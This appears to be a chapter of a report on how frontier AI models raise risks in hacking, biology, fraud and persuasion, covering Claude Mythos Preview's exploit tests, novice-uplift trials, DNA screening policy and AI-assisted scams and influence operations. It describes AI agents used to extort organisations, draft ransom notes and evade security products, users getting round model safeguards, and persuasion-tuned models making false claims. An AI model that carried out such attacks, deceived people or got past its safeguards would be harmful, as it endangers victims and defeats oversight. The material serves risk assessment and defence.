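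In 88.5 per cent of cases the model refused or gave only generic information. The test measured willingness to help with fraud as much as skill at it. The models that gave the most practical help tended to be those whose safeguards someone had removed, and the highest predicted score for such help belonged to a small model with eight billion parameters. Larger and newer models were not clearly more helpful, but this doesn't show that skill at fraud is unrelated to general ability. To separate skill from willingness, researchers would have to compare small and large models that all have their safeguards off, as AISI does in its cyber ranges.

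The study also covered only text, while much of the reported AI fraud involves fake images and video. There is still no good measurement of whether AI's skill at fraud is rising along with its other dangerous skills.

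## Claude Mythos Preview and the response to it

On 7 April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it had decided not to release to the public. The model was better than its predecessor at most kinds of work, and it was also very good at breaking into computers. Anthropic tested it on biology, chemistry and political manipulation as well as hacking, so the results offer an unusually direct check on whether one advance raises the risk of several kinds of harm at once.

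### A by-product of better programming

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), who work at Anthropic, wrote in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that the company had not explicitly trained the model to hack. They attributed its hacking skill to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, and wrote that the same improvements that made it better at repairing flaws also made it better at exploiting them.

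An attacker who finds a flaw in a program still needs an exploit, which is a way to use the flaw to do something the program's owner never allowed. Claude Opus 4.6, the previous model, was good at finding flaws but hardly ever managed to exploit them. When Anthropic gave it known flaws in the Firefox browser, it produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Mythos Preview also found a 27-year-old flaw in an operating system known for its security, in a run of a thousand searches that cost less than $20,000 in total.

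Engineers at Anthropic with no security training asked Claude Mythos Preview to find a serious flaw overnight and had a complete exploit by morning. This result matters more than the model's scores because writing exploits used to take rare expertise.

Nobody outside Anthropic can inspect the training, and a model "not explicitly trained" to hack could still have had a great deal of programming practice, some of which presumably involved finding and fixing bugs. The statement is still believable. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was also ahead of the trend in hacking, so the result wasn't peculiar to one company's methods. But because programming and hacking overlap so much, this is good evidence that ordinary commercial progress makes models better at hacking, and rather poor evidence that it makes them better at helping with poisoning.

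### What outside testers found

The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded on 73 per cent of expert-level tasks. It was also the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a person about 20 hours. It finished the attack in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

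The model failed on a second simulation, called Cooling Tower, which includes industrial control equipment. The institute warned against reading much into this, because the model got stuck among the ordinary office computers and so the test didn't show what it could do with the industrial ones. That spring, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts and the company network in six of ten.

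Neither simulation had defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. The institute therefore concluded that the model could take over small, weakly defended networks once somebody had given it a way in, but would not say whether it could beat a well-defended one. Anthropic's report on the model includes a result from outside testing that is encouraging for defenders. The model found no new way out of a properly configured and fully updated sandbox (a sealed-off test computer).

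Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviews whether the alarm was justified. Epoch combined about 15 tests, most of them about exploiting security flaws, and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. Some people had called the two models equal, partly because they relied on results from an early version of Mythos Preview and partly because several tests were too easy to reveal a difference.

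Epoch was less sure that the model was much better at finding flaws. Serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 large organisations in May were 262 per cent above the 2025 level, but those organisations had just received large budgets for searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily audited piece of free software whose maintainers had already used several AI tools on it. Epoch concluded that the model's main advances were in exploiting flaws and in judging which ones were real and serious.

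University researchers soon produced harder tests, described in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026). On one, Mythos Preview gained full control using 21 of 41 known flaws in a widely used browser engine. Only one other model managed this, with two of the flaws. Anthropic ran its own models on this test, but the researchers who designed it checked the results.

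### The same model in biology and manipulation

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report that accompanied the model, covers the other domains. In one trial, biologists with doctorates but no weapons experience had 16 hours to write laboratory instructions for producing a difficult virus. Graders looked for 18 kinds of error, any of which would have ruined the procedure. People using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 of these errors, and people using Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6. Nobody wrote a complete set of instructions, and the best attempt had two of these errors. Anthropic had decided beforehand to treat an average below 1.8 as notable.

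More than a dozen specialists also tried to plan a biological or chemical attack with the model's help, then rated that help from 0 to 4. The median rating was 2, meaning the model saved an expert meaningful time, and nobody gave it a 4. The specialists found that it was very good at pulling together published research from different fields, but that it overcomplicated things and would elaborate a bad idea without objecting to it.

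To test manipulation, Anthropic had a version of the model without its usual safety training run two campaigns on simulated social media. This version completed more of the work than the model's predecessor but needed a person to direct most of the steps. The version that partners received refused almost everything in the test.

The table sets these results beside two of the hacking tests, one from Cheng and colleagues and one from the AI Security Institute.

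| Domain | Test | Claude Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber attack | Known flaws exploited, out of 898 | 15 | 157 |
| Cyber attack | Average steps completed in the company network, out of 32 | 16 | 22 |
| Biology | Virology questions that include images | 48.3% | 57.4% |
| Biology | Ruinous errors in the virus instructions, out of 18 (fewer is better) | 6.6 | 4.3 |
| Manipulation | Campaign to discourage voters | 54.4% | 59.5% |
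| Manipulation | Campaign to inflame social divisions | 33.7% | 42.1% |

The same advance raised scores in all three domains, but far more in one than in the others. The exact ratios mean little, because Opus 4.6 scored near zero at exploiting flaws and already scored well above the experts' 22 per cent average on the virology questions. The trials with volunteers were also small. The group using Opus 4.6 made more errors than an earlier group using Opus 4.5, probably because of chance and slightly different conditions.

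Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, drew a stronger conclusion, which thezvi quotes in *Claude Mythos #3*. He said that the model was no better at biology than the last one, so it had been tuned for particular tasks and was not a major step towards general intelligence. He overstated the lack of progress in biology. The model improved on most of the tests and was the first to come close to leading experts at designing biological sequences, though it did worse than its two predecessors on a test of getting past DNA suppliers' screening. He was right that the progress was uneven. Anthropic judged that the risk from known biological and chemical weapons was about the same as before.

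The next model, Claude Mythos 5, reversed the pattern. Anthropic released it in June and described it as only modestly better than Mythos Preview at hacking. But whether it could help create new biological or chemical weapons had become a "much less clear judgment", and Anthropic thought that a version without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. With Mythos 5.1, Anthropic again judged that the model fell short of replacing the rare experts such a project would need, and again said it was uncertain. So the dangerous skills jumped at different times, but within a few months of each other. Anyone who had reassured public health agencies based on the April results would have had to revise that advice by the summer.

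Mythos Preview also had different safeguards for biology and hacking, and neither would have worked in place of the other. For biology, Anthropic ran classifiers, separate programs that check each exchange as it happens and block dangerous content, and it controlled who could be exempt from them. For hacking, similar classifiers monitored use but blocked nothing, because defenders testing a network need the same skills as attackers. Anthropic relied instead on limiting access to a short list of people.

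### The HAWK signature scheme

Mythos Preview also proved useful for the mathematics behind computer security. A digital signature lets a computer check that a message or website is genuine. HAWK was a new signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, which may one day break today's schemes. It was a candidate in a competition that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology opened in 2022, and it had survived two years of expert review.

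On 28 July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK that the model had found in about 60 hours for about $100,000. The attack cut HAWK's effective key strength in half. For the smallest version, the expected work of breaking a key fell from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions remained impractical to attack, but HAWK would need keys twice as long to be as secure as intended, which would remove much of its appeal. The researcher who guided the model knew theoretical computer science but was not a specialist in this branch of cryptography.

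Nobody was using HAWK to protect anything. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) calls it an experimental system, and PostQuantum.com, a trade site, reported that the designers withdrew it the day after the announcement. The discovery went about as well as one of its kind can, because the competition existed to find weaknesses before anyone relied on the winner, and Anthropic could warn the few designers privately in June. The attack was also easy to check, because anyone could run it. Anthropic's other main result that day, an attack on a weakened form of the most widely used encryption standard, took the model a week to find and two researchers nearly a month to verify.

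### Who got help, and when

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to defenders through a programme called Project Glasswing. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also received access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for using the model and gave $4 million to groups that support open-source software, which is free for anyone to use, inspect and change.

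This was extremely fast by the standards of earlier technologies. Anthropic's staff first used the model widely on 24 February, and many partners had been using it for several weeks by the announcement on 7 April. The choice of partners also made sense, because organisations in every sector run the partners' software.

Still, a private company had decided which parts of the economy would see the danger first, and its named partners included only one bank, JPMorganChase, and no hospital, power company, water utility or regulator.

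Bank regulators can make a bank install patches and rehearse its recovery, but they can't repair the software that banks buy, which is where the correlated failures that worry the International Monetary Fund would begin. They depended on the technology companies in Glasswing for those repairs. Banks with access to the model also found other uses for it. At one bank, it helped stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after a criminal had taken over a customer's email account and made fake phone calls. A general-purpose model can therefore also help defenders in more than one domain.

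Hospitals, power companies and water utilities waited about two months for access. *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 150 organisations* (Tarre, 2026) reported in June that the programme was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, some of them in those sectors. That is a tiny share of the organisations in those sectors. A small hospital might not gain much from access anyway, since it mostly runs other people's software. It needs the patches and somebody to install them. In October Anthropic replaced the invitations with a programme that security professionals can apply to, which helps organisations that employ them.

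Open-source maintainers, many of them volunteers, got plenty of attention but not enough help. In remarks collected by the programmer Simon Willison, Daniel Stenberg, who leads the curl project, said that bug reports written with AI had gone from rubbish to real reports, and that he was spending hours a day on them. The Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing* warned that adding a flood of newly found flaws to maintainers' existing workload could be catastrophic.

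Anthropic's progress report of 22 May, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), shows that flaws were being found faster than they were fixed. The partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software. Anthropic had also reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source projects, who had patched 75. Some maintainers asked it to slow down. Companies repairing their own code went faster, fixing more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks with a weaker model that anyone could buy. The open-source number was low partly because maintainers normally get 90 days before a flaw becomes public, but Anthropic acknowledged that they were overloaded.

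On 23 June, 11 weeks after the announcement, *AI could breach government and business defenses in months, not years* (Regan, 2026) reported a public warning from an international alliance of intelligence agencies. The agencies expected AI models to be able to overwhelm the defences of governments and businesses within months. In April, the AI Security Institute had been unwilling to say whether a model could defeat a well-defended network, but the agencies evidently thought that one soon would.

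On 27 August the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and dozens of other organisations published an open letter warning of a "limited window" to strengthen defences. The threat extended from hospitals to technology firms, according to CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"*. Readers had reason to be wary, because some of the signatories build the models they were warning about and also sell protection against them, but the warning was consistent with other evidence. Cheng and colleagues had predicted in May that models as capable as Mythos Preview would be widely available within 6 to 12 months, or between late November 2026 and May 2027. AISI's estimate of how far open-weight models lag in cyber skills points to a slightly earlier date.

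Anthropic announced no equivalent of Glasswing for biology or manipulation. Glasswing's terms restricted partners to cyber security work, so a vaccine laboratory or an election office could not have used the model for its own defence even as a member. OpenAI's similar programme, Daybreak, was also for finding flaws in software. The smaller gains in the other domains partly explain this. Biology also has no quick equivalent of a patch, because a new vaccine takes months at best to develop and produce. That delay would be a reason to give biologists a head start as well, particularly after the uncertain judgement about Mythos 5 in June.

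### Is ordinary security enough?

Bruce Schneier, a security expert, thinks the press fell for a public relations exercise. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* he says Mythos is not better than other models at finding flaws. He finds it odd that so few of the flaws have been patched, and he objects that Anthropic is asking people to trust it while withholding the details.

Epoch's review partly supports Schneier's complaint, since the model's advantage at finding flaws is uncertain. But the complaint leaves out exploitation, where there is strong evidence of a large jump, some of it from outside Anthropic. The company also has a good reason for keeping unpatched flaws secret, and independent security firms had checked most of the 1,752 reports assessed by May. About 91 per cent of those reports were correct, but only 62 per cent of the flaws were as serious as the model had estimated,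 so the headline totals need discounting.

A better argument for the sceptics is that the recommended defences are ordinary. The AI Security Institute advised organisations to install updates, control who has access, configure systems securely and keep good logs. Anthropic gave much the same advice in May and admitted that none of it was new. Mythos Preview could not escape the updated sandbox, which suggests that such measures work. Carlini and colleagues also expect defenders to eventually gain more than attackers from these models, as happened with fuzzers, though they think the transition may be "tumultuous".

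In November 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which had criticised the response to the Morris worm in 1989, published *AI and Cybersecurity*, an assessment that draws on a meeting of experts from government, industry and universities. GAO found that AI had mostly magnified the reach and impact of traditional attacks. In one of its examples, from February 2026, an attacker with little skill used several commercial AI services to launch a widespread attack. The attacker used stolen passwords to get into devices that had weak passwords and no second login check. Precautions that security experts had recommended for years would probably have stopped the attack.

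This helps the sceptics less than it first appears to. Many organisations still lack a second login check, as Change Healthcare did in 2024, and AI lets an unskilled attacker look for them all at once. Ordinary security may be enough for a bank that practises it, but a town's water system that doesn't may still be vulnerable. Ordinary security also can't protect anyone from a flaw that an attacker finds before the software's maker does, although dividing up networks and keeping backups will limit the damage. In GAO's other, more sophisticated example, from June, an attacker used several AI agents to test malicious code against different security products and learn how to avoid detection.

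Several of GAO's experts also named fragmented regulation and poor data sharing as key challenges for defenders. GAO noted that no widely accepted criteria exist for judging how good a generative AI model is at attack or defence. It set out 16 policy options without recommending any of them. They include harmonising cyber security requirements, applying basic precautions more consistently and improving the exchange of information about threats, which President Clinton's directive had asked the same sectors to do in 1998.

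## Measured effects in biology, fraud and persuasion

High test scores show what an AI model can do when experts ask the questions. The model adds to harm only if someone gets useful help from it and then acts on that help in a laboratory, on the telephone or in an election. Researchers have run careful experiments on biology, where there are no known AI-assisted attacks to study. Fraud causes enormous losses, but researchers have run few experiments on it. Persuasion has been studied in both large experiments and real campaigns, and the campaigns have had far less impressive results.

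### What an uplift study measures

Uplift is how much better a person does at a task with AI than with the tools they would otherwise have. To measure it, researchers usually divide volunteers at random into two groups and give both the same task. One group can use AI models and the other has only the internet, since a criminal without a chatbot can still use a search engine. Assignment is random because people who choose to use AI may already be more skilled or determined than those who don't.

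Early studies found that language models gave people little extra help with biological threats. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence, describes two of these studies. OpenAI gave 100 people tasks related to creating a biological threat. Those with GPT-4 were at most slightly more accurate than those with only the internet, and the difference could have been due to chance. RAND, an American research organisation, found no significant difference between attack plans written with and without a language model. Both studies used models that are now several generations old.

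### Writing instructions and doing the work

The UK AI Security Institute later found a much larger effect when it had people without expertise write a protocol, or set of laboratory instructions, for recovering a virus. Those using AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). A protocol counted as feasible only if it had every essential component.

Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so 4.7 times the odds does not mean 4.7 times as many successes. If 20 per cent of the internet group had succeeded, their odds would be 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. The AI group's odds would be 4.7 times that, or 1.175, which means a success rate of about 54 per cent. If only 1 per cent of the internet group had succeeded, the same ratio would put the AI group's success rate at about 4.5 per cent.

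Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, also found a large effect on work done at a computer. Across eight sets of difficult biology problems, some of which allowed up to 13 hours, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without it. They beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets where the researchers could compare the two. The models often scored higher alone than when a novice was using them. About 90 per cent of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. The samples were small, with ten people answering the written questions and 47 doing the programming tasks.

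Someone has to carry out a protocol before it can infect anyone. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest test of that step, a trial by Active Site, a research group in Massachusetts. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience spent up to eight weeks working alone in a real laboratory on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked with a harmless virus. Half of them could use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off.

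Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent) completed the core tasks.

People with AI did better on four of the trial's five tasks, though none of those differences was statistically significant among all participants. The gap was clearest in growing cells, where 69 per cent of the AI group succeeded compared with 55 per cent of the internet group, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

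That range runs from a small hindrance to a large benefit. It is wide because far fewer people succeeded than the researchers had expected. They had planned for about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to complete the core tasks. At the actual success rates, the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. It is therefore good evidence against a huge effect from the models of mid-2025, but it does little to rule out a moderate one.

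AISI's 4.7 and Active Site's 1.4 are not directly comparable, because the first is a ratio of odds and the second is a ratio of success rates. In the example above, where a fifth of the internet group succeeded, odds 4.7 times as high meant a success rate 2.7 times as high. AI still helped more with writing than with laboratory work, but the gap is smaller than the roughly threefold difference between 4.7 and 1.4.

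### Why the laboratory results were weaker

The usual explanation is tacit knowledge, practical know-how that people learn by doing a job and find hard to put into words. Both groups in Active Site's trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because a video shows what a healthy sample looks like and how to hold the equipment. Novices also can't always tell when an answer is wrong. Experts write most benchmark questions, in technical language that a beginner wouldn't know to use.

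*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the trial participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models, and suggests that the models' mistakes were a large part of the problem. It concentrated on a planning step that needs only a computer. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as getting this step right, of whom 12 went on to succeed at the practical work. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used a plan that could have worked. Counting only those 29 raises the success rate for the practical work from 21 to 41 per cent.

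The higher figure may overstate the novices' ability, because those who planned correctly were probably more careful in the laboratory too. But the finding gives reason to expect more novices to succeed with better models, which give fewer wrong answers even though they do not improve anyone's manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled people in 2025. Nobody has yet published a trial of the same size with the newer models.

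Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), of SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation that carried out the second analysis with RAND, go further. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, they argue that the simplest forms of biological misuse require only basic laboratory skills, so society shouldn't count on inexperience for protection. Active Site's results partly support this argument. Most people in both groups who tried to grow cells managed it without a teacher, though the researchers had expected the task to be hard. But more than nine in ten participants failed to complete the core sequence, even with a fully equipped laboratory and without having to find the money, premises or materials that a real attacker would need.

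Studies disagree on whether people who use AI more are more likely to succeed. AISI reports that novices in its internal laboratory studies were more likely to succeed if they interacted more with the model. Hong and colleagues found no such link for growing cells, and 40 per cent of their AI group never uploaded a picture for the model to examine. The amount of use may matter less than knowing what to ask. If so, people with some training could gain more than complete beginners, as *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests. People with some training are also more plausible attackers, but large laboratory trials have so far left them out. The specialists who tried planning attacks with Claude Mythos Preview rated its help as useful, but they worked only on paper.

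Laboratory trials are also slow. Active Site finished its experiment in August 2025 and published in February 2026, by which time the companies had released better models. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* recommends running such trials about every six months and says they are limited mainly by a shortage of people who can organise them, not of money. It also advises AI companies to build safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need for them. That is sensible, because by the time a trial showed a large effect, the public would already have been using the models for months.

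Automation could eventually remove some of the manual work. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, discusses AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn written requests into DNA experiments and run the instruments. People still had to build it, prepare its chemicals, restock it and intervene when equipment failed. Turner stresses that the experiments do not show that a novice could use it for dangerous work. Such a laboratory would give users a way around the existing chokepoint if nobody checked their requests. If its operator checked every request, the laboratory would itself be a new chokepoint.

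### Screening orders for DNA

Making a virus from its sequence generally requires made-to-order genetic material, so screening by suppliers works whether the customer got the idea from a chatbot or a textbook. That makes screening the most promising point of control in biology.

Screening orders for synthetic nucleic acids was voluntary almost everywhere until recently. Scientists made poliovirus from scratch in 2002, and within a few years private groups had written screening software that companies could choose to use, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026). A 2024 US framework asked suppliers to vouch for their own screening. On 5 November 2026, 15 months after its own deadline, the White House replaced that framework with rules that let the government check and enforce compliance.

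NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the new rules for anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research. (NTI, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, is a non-profit that also works on biological threats.) They must buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the chemical units of DNA), verify their customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. Machines that make DNA on a laboratory bench must not run any job that an approved screening system hasn't authorised. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding immediately and be barred from federal money for up to five years, and the violation can count against their whole university.

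The policy takes full effect in October 2027, but even then it will not cover laboratories, companies or individuals who use private money. A supplier with both publicly and privately funded customers may decide to screen everyone, but one with only privately funded customers has little reason to pay for screening. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by the journal *Science*, describes two more weaknesses. The rules apply only to new benchtop machines, not the many already in laboratories, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which has to write the standards and test the suppliers, may not get the money to do so. The article also quotes Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, who supports screening but wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would also help against natural outbreaks.

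Bills in both houses of Congress would extend screening of DNA orders to private customers. Unusually, much of the industry wants this. In June 2026 the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI and leaders of American DNA manufacturers signed an open letter asking for mandatory screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Responsible suppliers also have a commercial motive, since they compete with firms that skip the checks. AI companies lose nothing under the proposal because DNA suppliers would do the screening, but that doesn't make it a bad proposal.

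The European Commission has also included screening in a proposed biotechnology law, according to the American advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) compares American policy with efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand, and suggests that foreign suppliers may adopt American standards to sell to American laboratories. This could spread screening faster than a treaty would, though suppliers that don't need the American market could ignore those standards.

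The 2030 targets set by Sentinel Bio, a charity that funds biosecurity work, show how much remains to be done. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) calls for more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and for 90 per cent to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. It also calls for rules that leave would-be attackers unsure which suppliers are lax. Meeting those targets would still leave up to a fifth of suppliers without full screening.

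### How much fraud involves AI

Americans reported losing $20.877 billion to internet crime in 2025, 26 per cent more than the year before, according to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center. Fraud made up $17.7 billion of this, according to Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026). Investment fraud caused the largest losses of any crime type, at $8.6 billion. Business email compromise, in which a criminal poses as a manager or supplier to get a payment sent to the wrong account, was second at $3 billion. The FBI published these figures in April 2026, and comparable ones for 2026 are not due until 2027.

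For the first time, the FBI also counted complaints that mentioned AI. PPC Land reports 22,364 of these out of 1,008,597, with losses of $893 million, or about 2 per cent of complaints and 4 per cent of the money lost. Investment fraud accounted for $632 million of the AI total, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. This probably explains why the average loss in an AI complaint, about $40,000, was nearly double the average for all complaints, since investment fraud tends to cause large losses with or without AI.

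These numbers are a weak measure of what AI contributed. The FBI says it may be undercounting. Criminals use AI to make false social media profiles, cloned voices, identity documents and videos of celebrities or relatives, as KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) explains, and the people who fall for these may be the ones who don't recognise them as AI-made. The FBI could also be overcounting, because someone who lost money to a worthless "AI trading" scheme might mention AI even if the people behind it never used any.

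AI-linked losses also can't account for most of the recent increase. Total losses rose by about $4.3 billion in 2025, so even if all $893 million in AI-linked losses had been new that year, they would explain only about a fifth of the rise. The rest came from frauds that nobody linked to AI, though it may have been used in some of them without being noticed.

In the best-known case of deepfake payment fraud, in January 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message, supposedly from the company's chief financial officer, asking for a secret transaction. The employee suspected phishing but then joined a video call with deepfakes of the finance chief and several colleagues. The employee made 15 transfers to five bank accounts, totalling about HK$200 million ($25 million), and discovered the fraud only after checking with head office. Hong Kong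 police thought the criminals had prepared the videos in advance from existing footage, which would not have required a model that could hold a conversation. The video call overcame the suspicion that the message had raised, but phoning head office on a known number before paying would have exposed the fraud.

Experiments on fraud are rarer than experiments on biology. In a 2024 study, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues sent phishing emails to 101 volunteers. About 54 per cent of recipients clicked the link in messages researched and written entirely by AI, the same proportion as for messages by human experts, compared with 12 per cent for ordinary spam. The AI matched skilled people without needing their help, which lets somebody target many more people individually. However, a click is only the first step in a fraud, and the volunteers lost no money.

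Reports from AI companies suggest that most criminals who use AI use it to speed up what they already do. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a scam network, apparently in Cambodia, that wanted to work faster and make fewer mistakes. By February 2026 OpenAI had found a network that posed as a dating agency for young men in Indonesia and used an automated chatbot alongside human operators. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) calls this combination unusual, so most romance scammers were evidently still typing their own messages or pasting them in.

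In August 2025 Anthropic described a hacker who had used its programming tool, Claude Code, against at least 17 organisations, including health care providers, emergency services and government bodies. The tool helped the hacker break in and choose what to steal. It also analysed the victims' finances to decide how much to demand, and drafted the ransom notes, some of which asked for more than $500,000. This is direct evidence that AI is a general-purpose enabler, because one product supplied programming, accounting and writing skills. It is only one case, though, and AI did more for this hacker, who had no specialists for those jobs, than it would for the many ransomware gangs that already had them.

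### Stopping the money

Fraudsters have to get paid however they deceive the victim, so banks have a chance to stop the fraud without having to recognise a deepfake. They can notice when a customer sends an unusual sum to a new account, and check whether the account holder's name matches the one the customer typed. Since October 2024, British banks have had to refund most people who were tricked into making a bank transfer, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving banks split the cost equally, so the bank that holds the criminal's account also has a reason to look harder at its customers. Banks may also delay a suspicious payment for up to 72 hours longer than before while they investigate.

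Speed also matters after the victim has paid. In 2024 the FBI asked banks to freeze about $850 million from recent frauds, and they froze about two-thirds of it. Cryptocurrency is harder to recover because no bank handles the transfer, and much investment fraud now uses it.

Telephone companies can block calls that show a false number. Ofcom expects British networks to stop calls from abroad that falsely show a British landline number, and American networks have to attach a digital signature to many calls so that the receiving network can check the number. In February 2024 the US Federal Communications Commission ruled that AI-cloned voices count as artificial voices under its rules on automated calls, which generally require the recipient's consent. These measures help against a cloned voice only on the ordinary telephone network, not in a WhatsApp call or a fake Zoom meeting.

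The defences against fraud therefore hold up fairly well as AI improves, but too much money was already being stolen despite them. A bank that would miss a suspicious payment from the victim of an old-fashioned scam will also miss one from the victim of a deepfake. If AI increases the number of convincing scam attempts, more customers will be defrauded even at a bank that stops the same proportion of frauds.

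### Persuasion in experiments

In December 2025, *Science* and *Nature* each published large experiments on whether talking with an AI model can change someone's political views. Both sets of experiments found that it can, mainly because the models supply many facts.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) was the larger study, testing 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 people in Britain. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation, and a control group showed how far opinions would have moved anyway. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51 per cent more persuasive. Changing its instructions, for example by telling it to use more evidence, raised the effect by up to 27 per cent. Using a larger model or tailoring the argument to the individual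 made much less difference.

The most persuasive version moved people by about 16 points on average, and those who had disagreed with its position beforehand by about 25. About 30 per cent of its factual claims were wrong. Across the 466,769 claims that the researchers checked, the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. This doesn't prove that false claims persuade better than true ones, because a model pushed to produce many factual claims may run out of true ones. More than a third of the persuasive effect remained a month later.

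Lin, Czarnek and colleagues studied real elections in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, published in *Nature*. They had people talk to a model that supported one of the two leading candidates.

| Election | Participants | Shift among opposing voters, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 2,306 | 3.9 towards Harris, 1.5 towards Trump |
| Canada, 2025 | 1,530 | About 10 |
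| Poland, 2025 | 2,118 | About 10 |

The larger of the two American figures is about four times the effect researchers had measured for television advertisements in earlier presidential elections. When Lin and colleagues stopped the models from using facts, they became much less persuasive. In all three countries, models supporting the right-wing candidate made more inaccurate claims.

Comparing AI with no conversation doesn't show how much AI would add for a campaign that could hire people to talk to voters. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) comes closer to measuring this. Its first study compared AI with ordinary online workers, winners of a persuasion tournament, and elite debaters, including four world champions. AI was more persuasive than even the experts. It also costs far less than a champion debater and can talk to thousands of people at once.

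In all of these experiments, the researchers paid people to take part in a political discussion by text and to finish it. A campaign has to persuade people to start talking, and most of them do not want to discuss politics with a stranger. Somebody who hears one side from a chatbot also hears from relatives, newspapers and the opposing party.

### Campaigns without an audience

Real influence operations have mostly failed at the step that the experiments skipped. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) described two groups of accounts, probably from China, that had used the company's models. One effort tried to stir up anger about data centres and tariffs. PC Gamer's *OpenAI says it busted a shadowy Chinese operation* described its effect as "basically nothing".

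In August, OpenAI banned Russian accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts based in Israel (OpenAI, *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia*, 2026). The campaign criticised the United States and NATO on Telegram and X and produced material supporting Germany's far-right AfD party (Fortune, 2026).

Operations that OpenAI reported on 8 October were more successful, helped by old methods. The Record, a cyber security news site, reported that Russian operators set up a front research centre in Latin America, staffed by local people who apparently didn't know whom they worked for. The operators used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents, and some of their claims spread far enough that officials had to deny them. Iranian operators invented seven journalists and got nearly 100 articles published or republished in about a dozen outlets. Their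 AI-written comments on social media seem to have drawn little attention. In both cases AI reduced the work of writing, but the operators reached readers by using the credibility of an institute or a news outlet.

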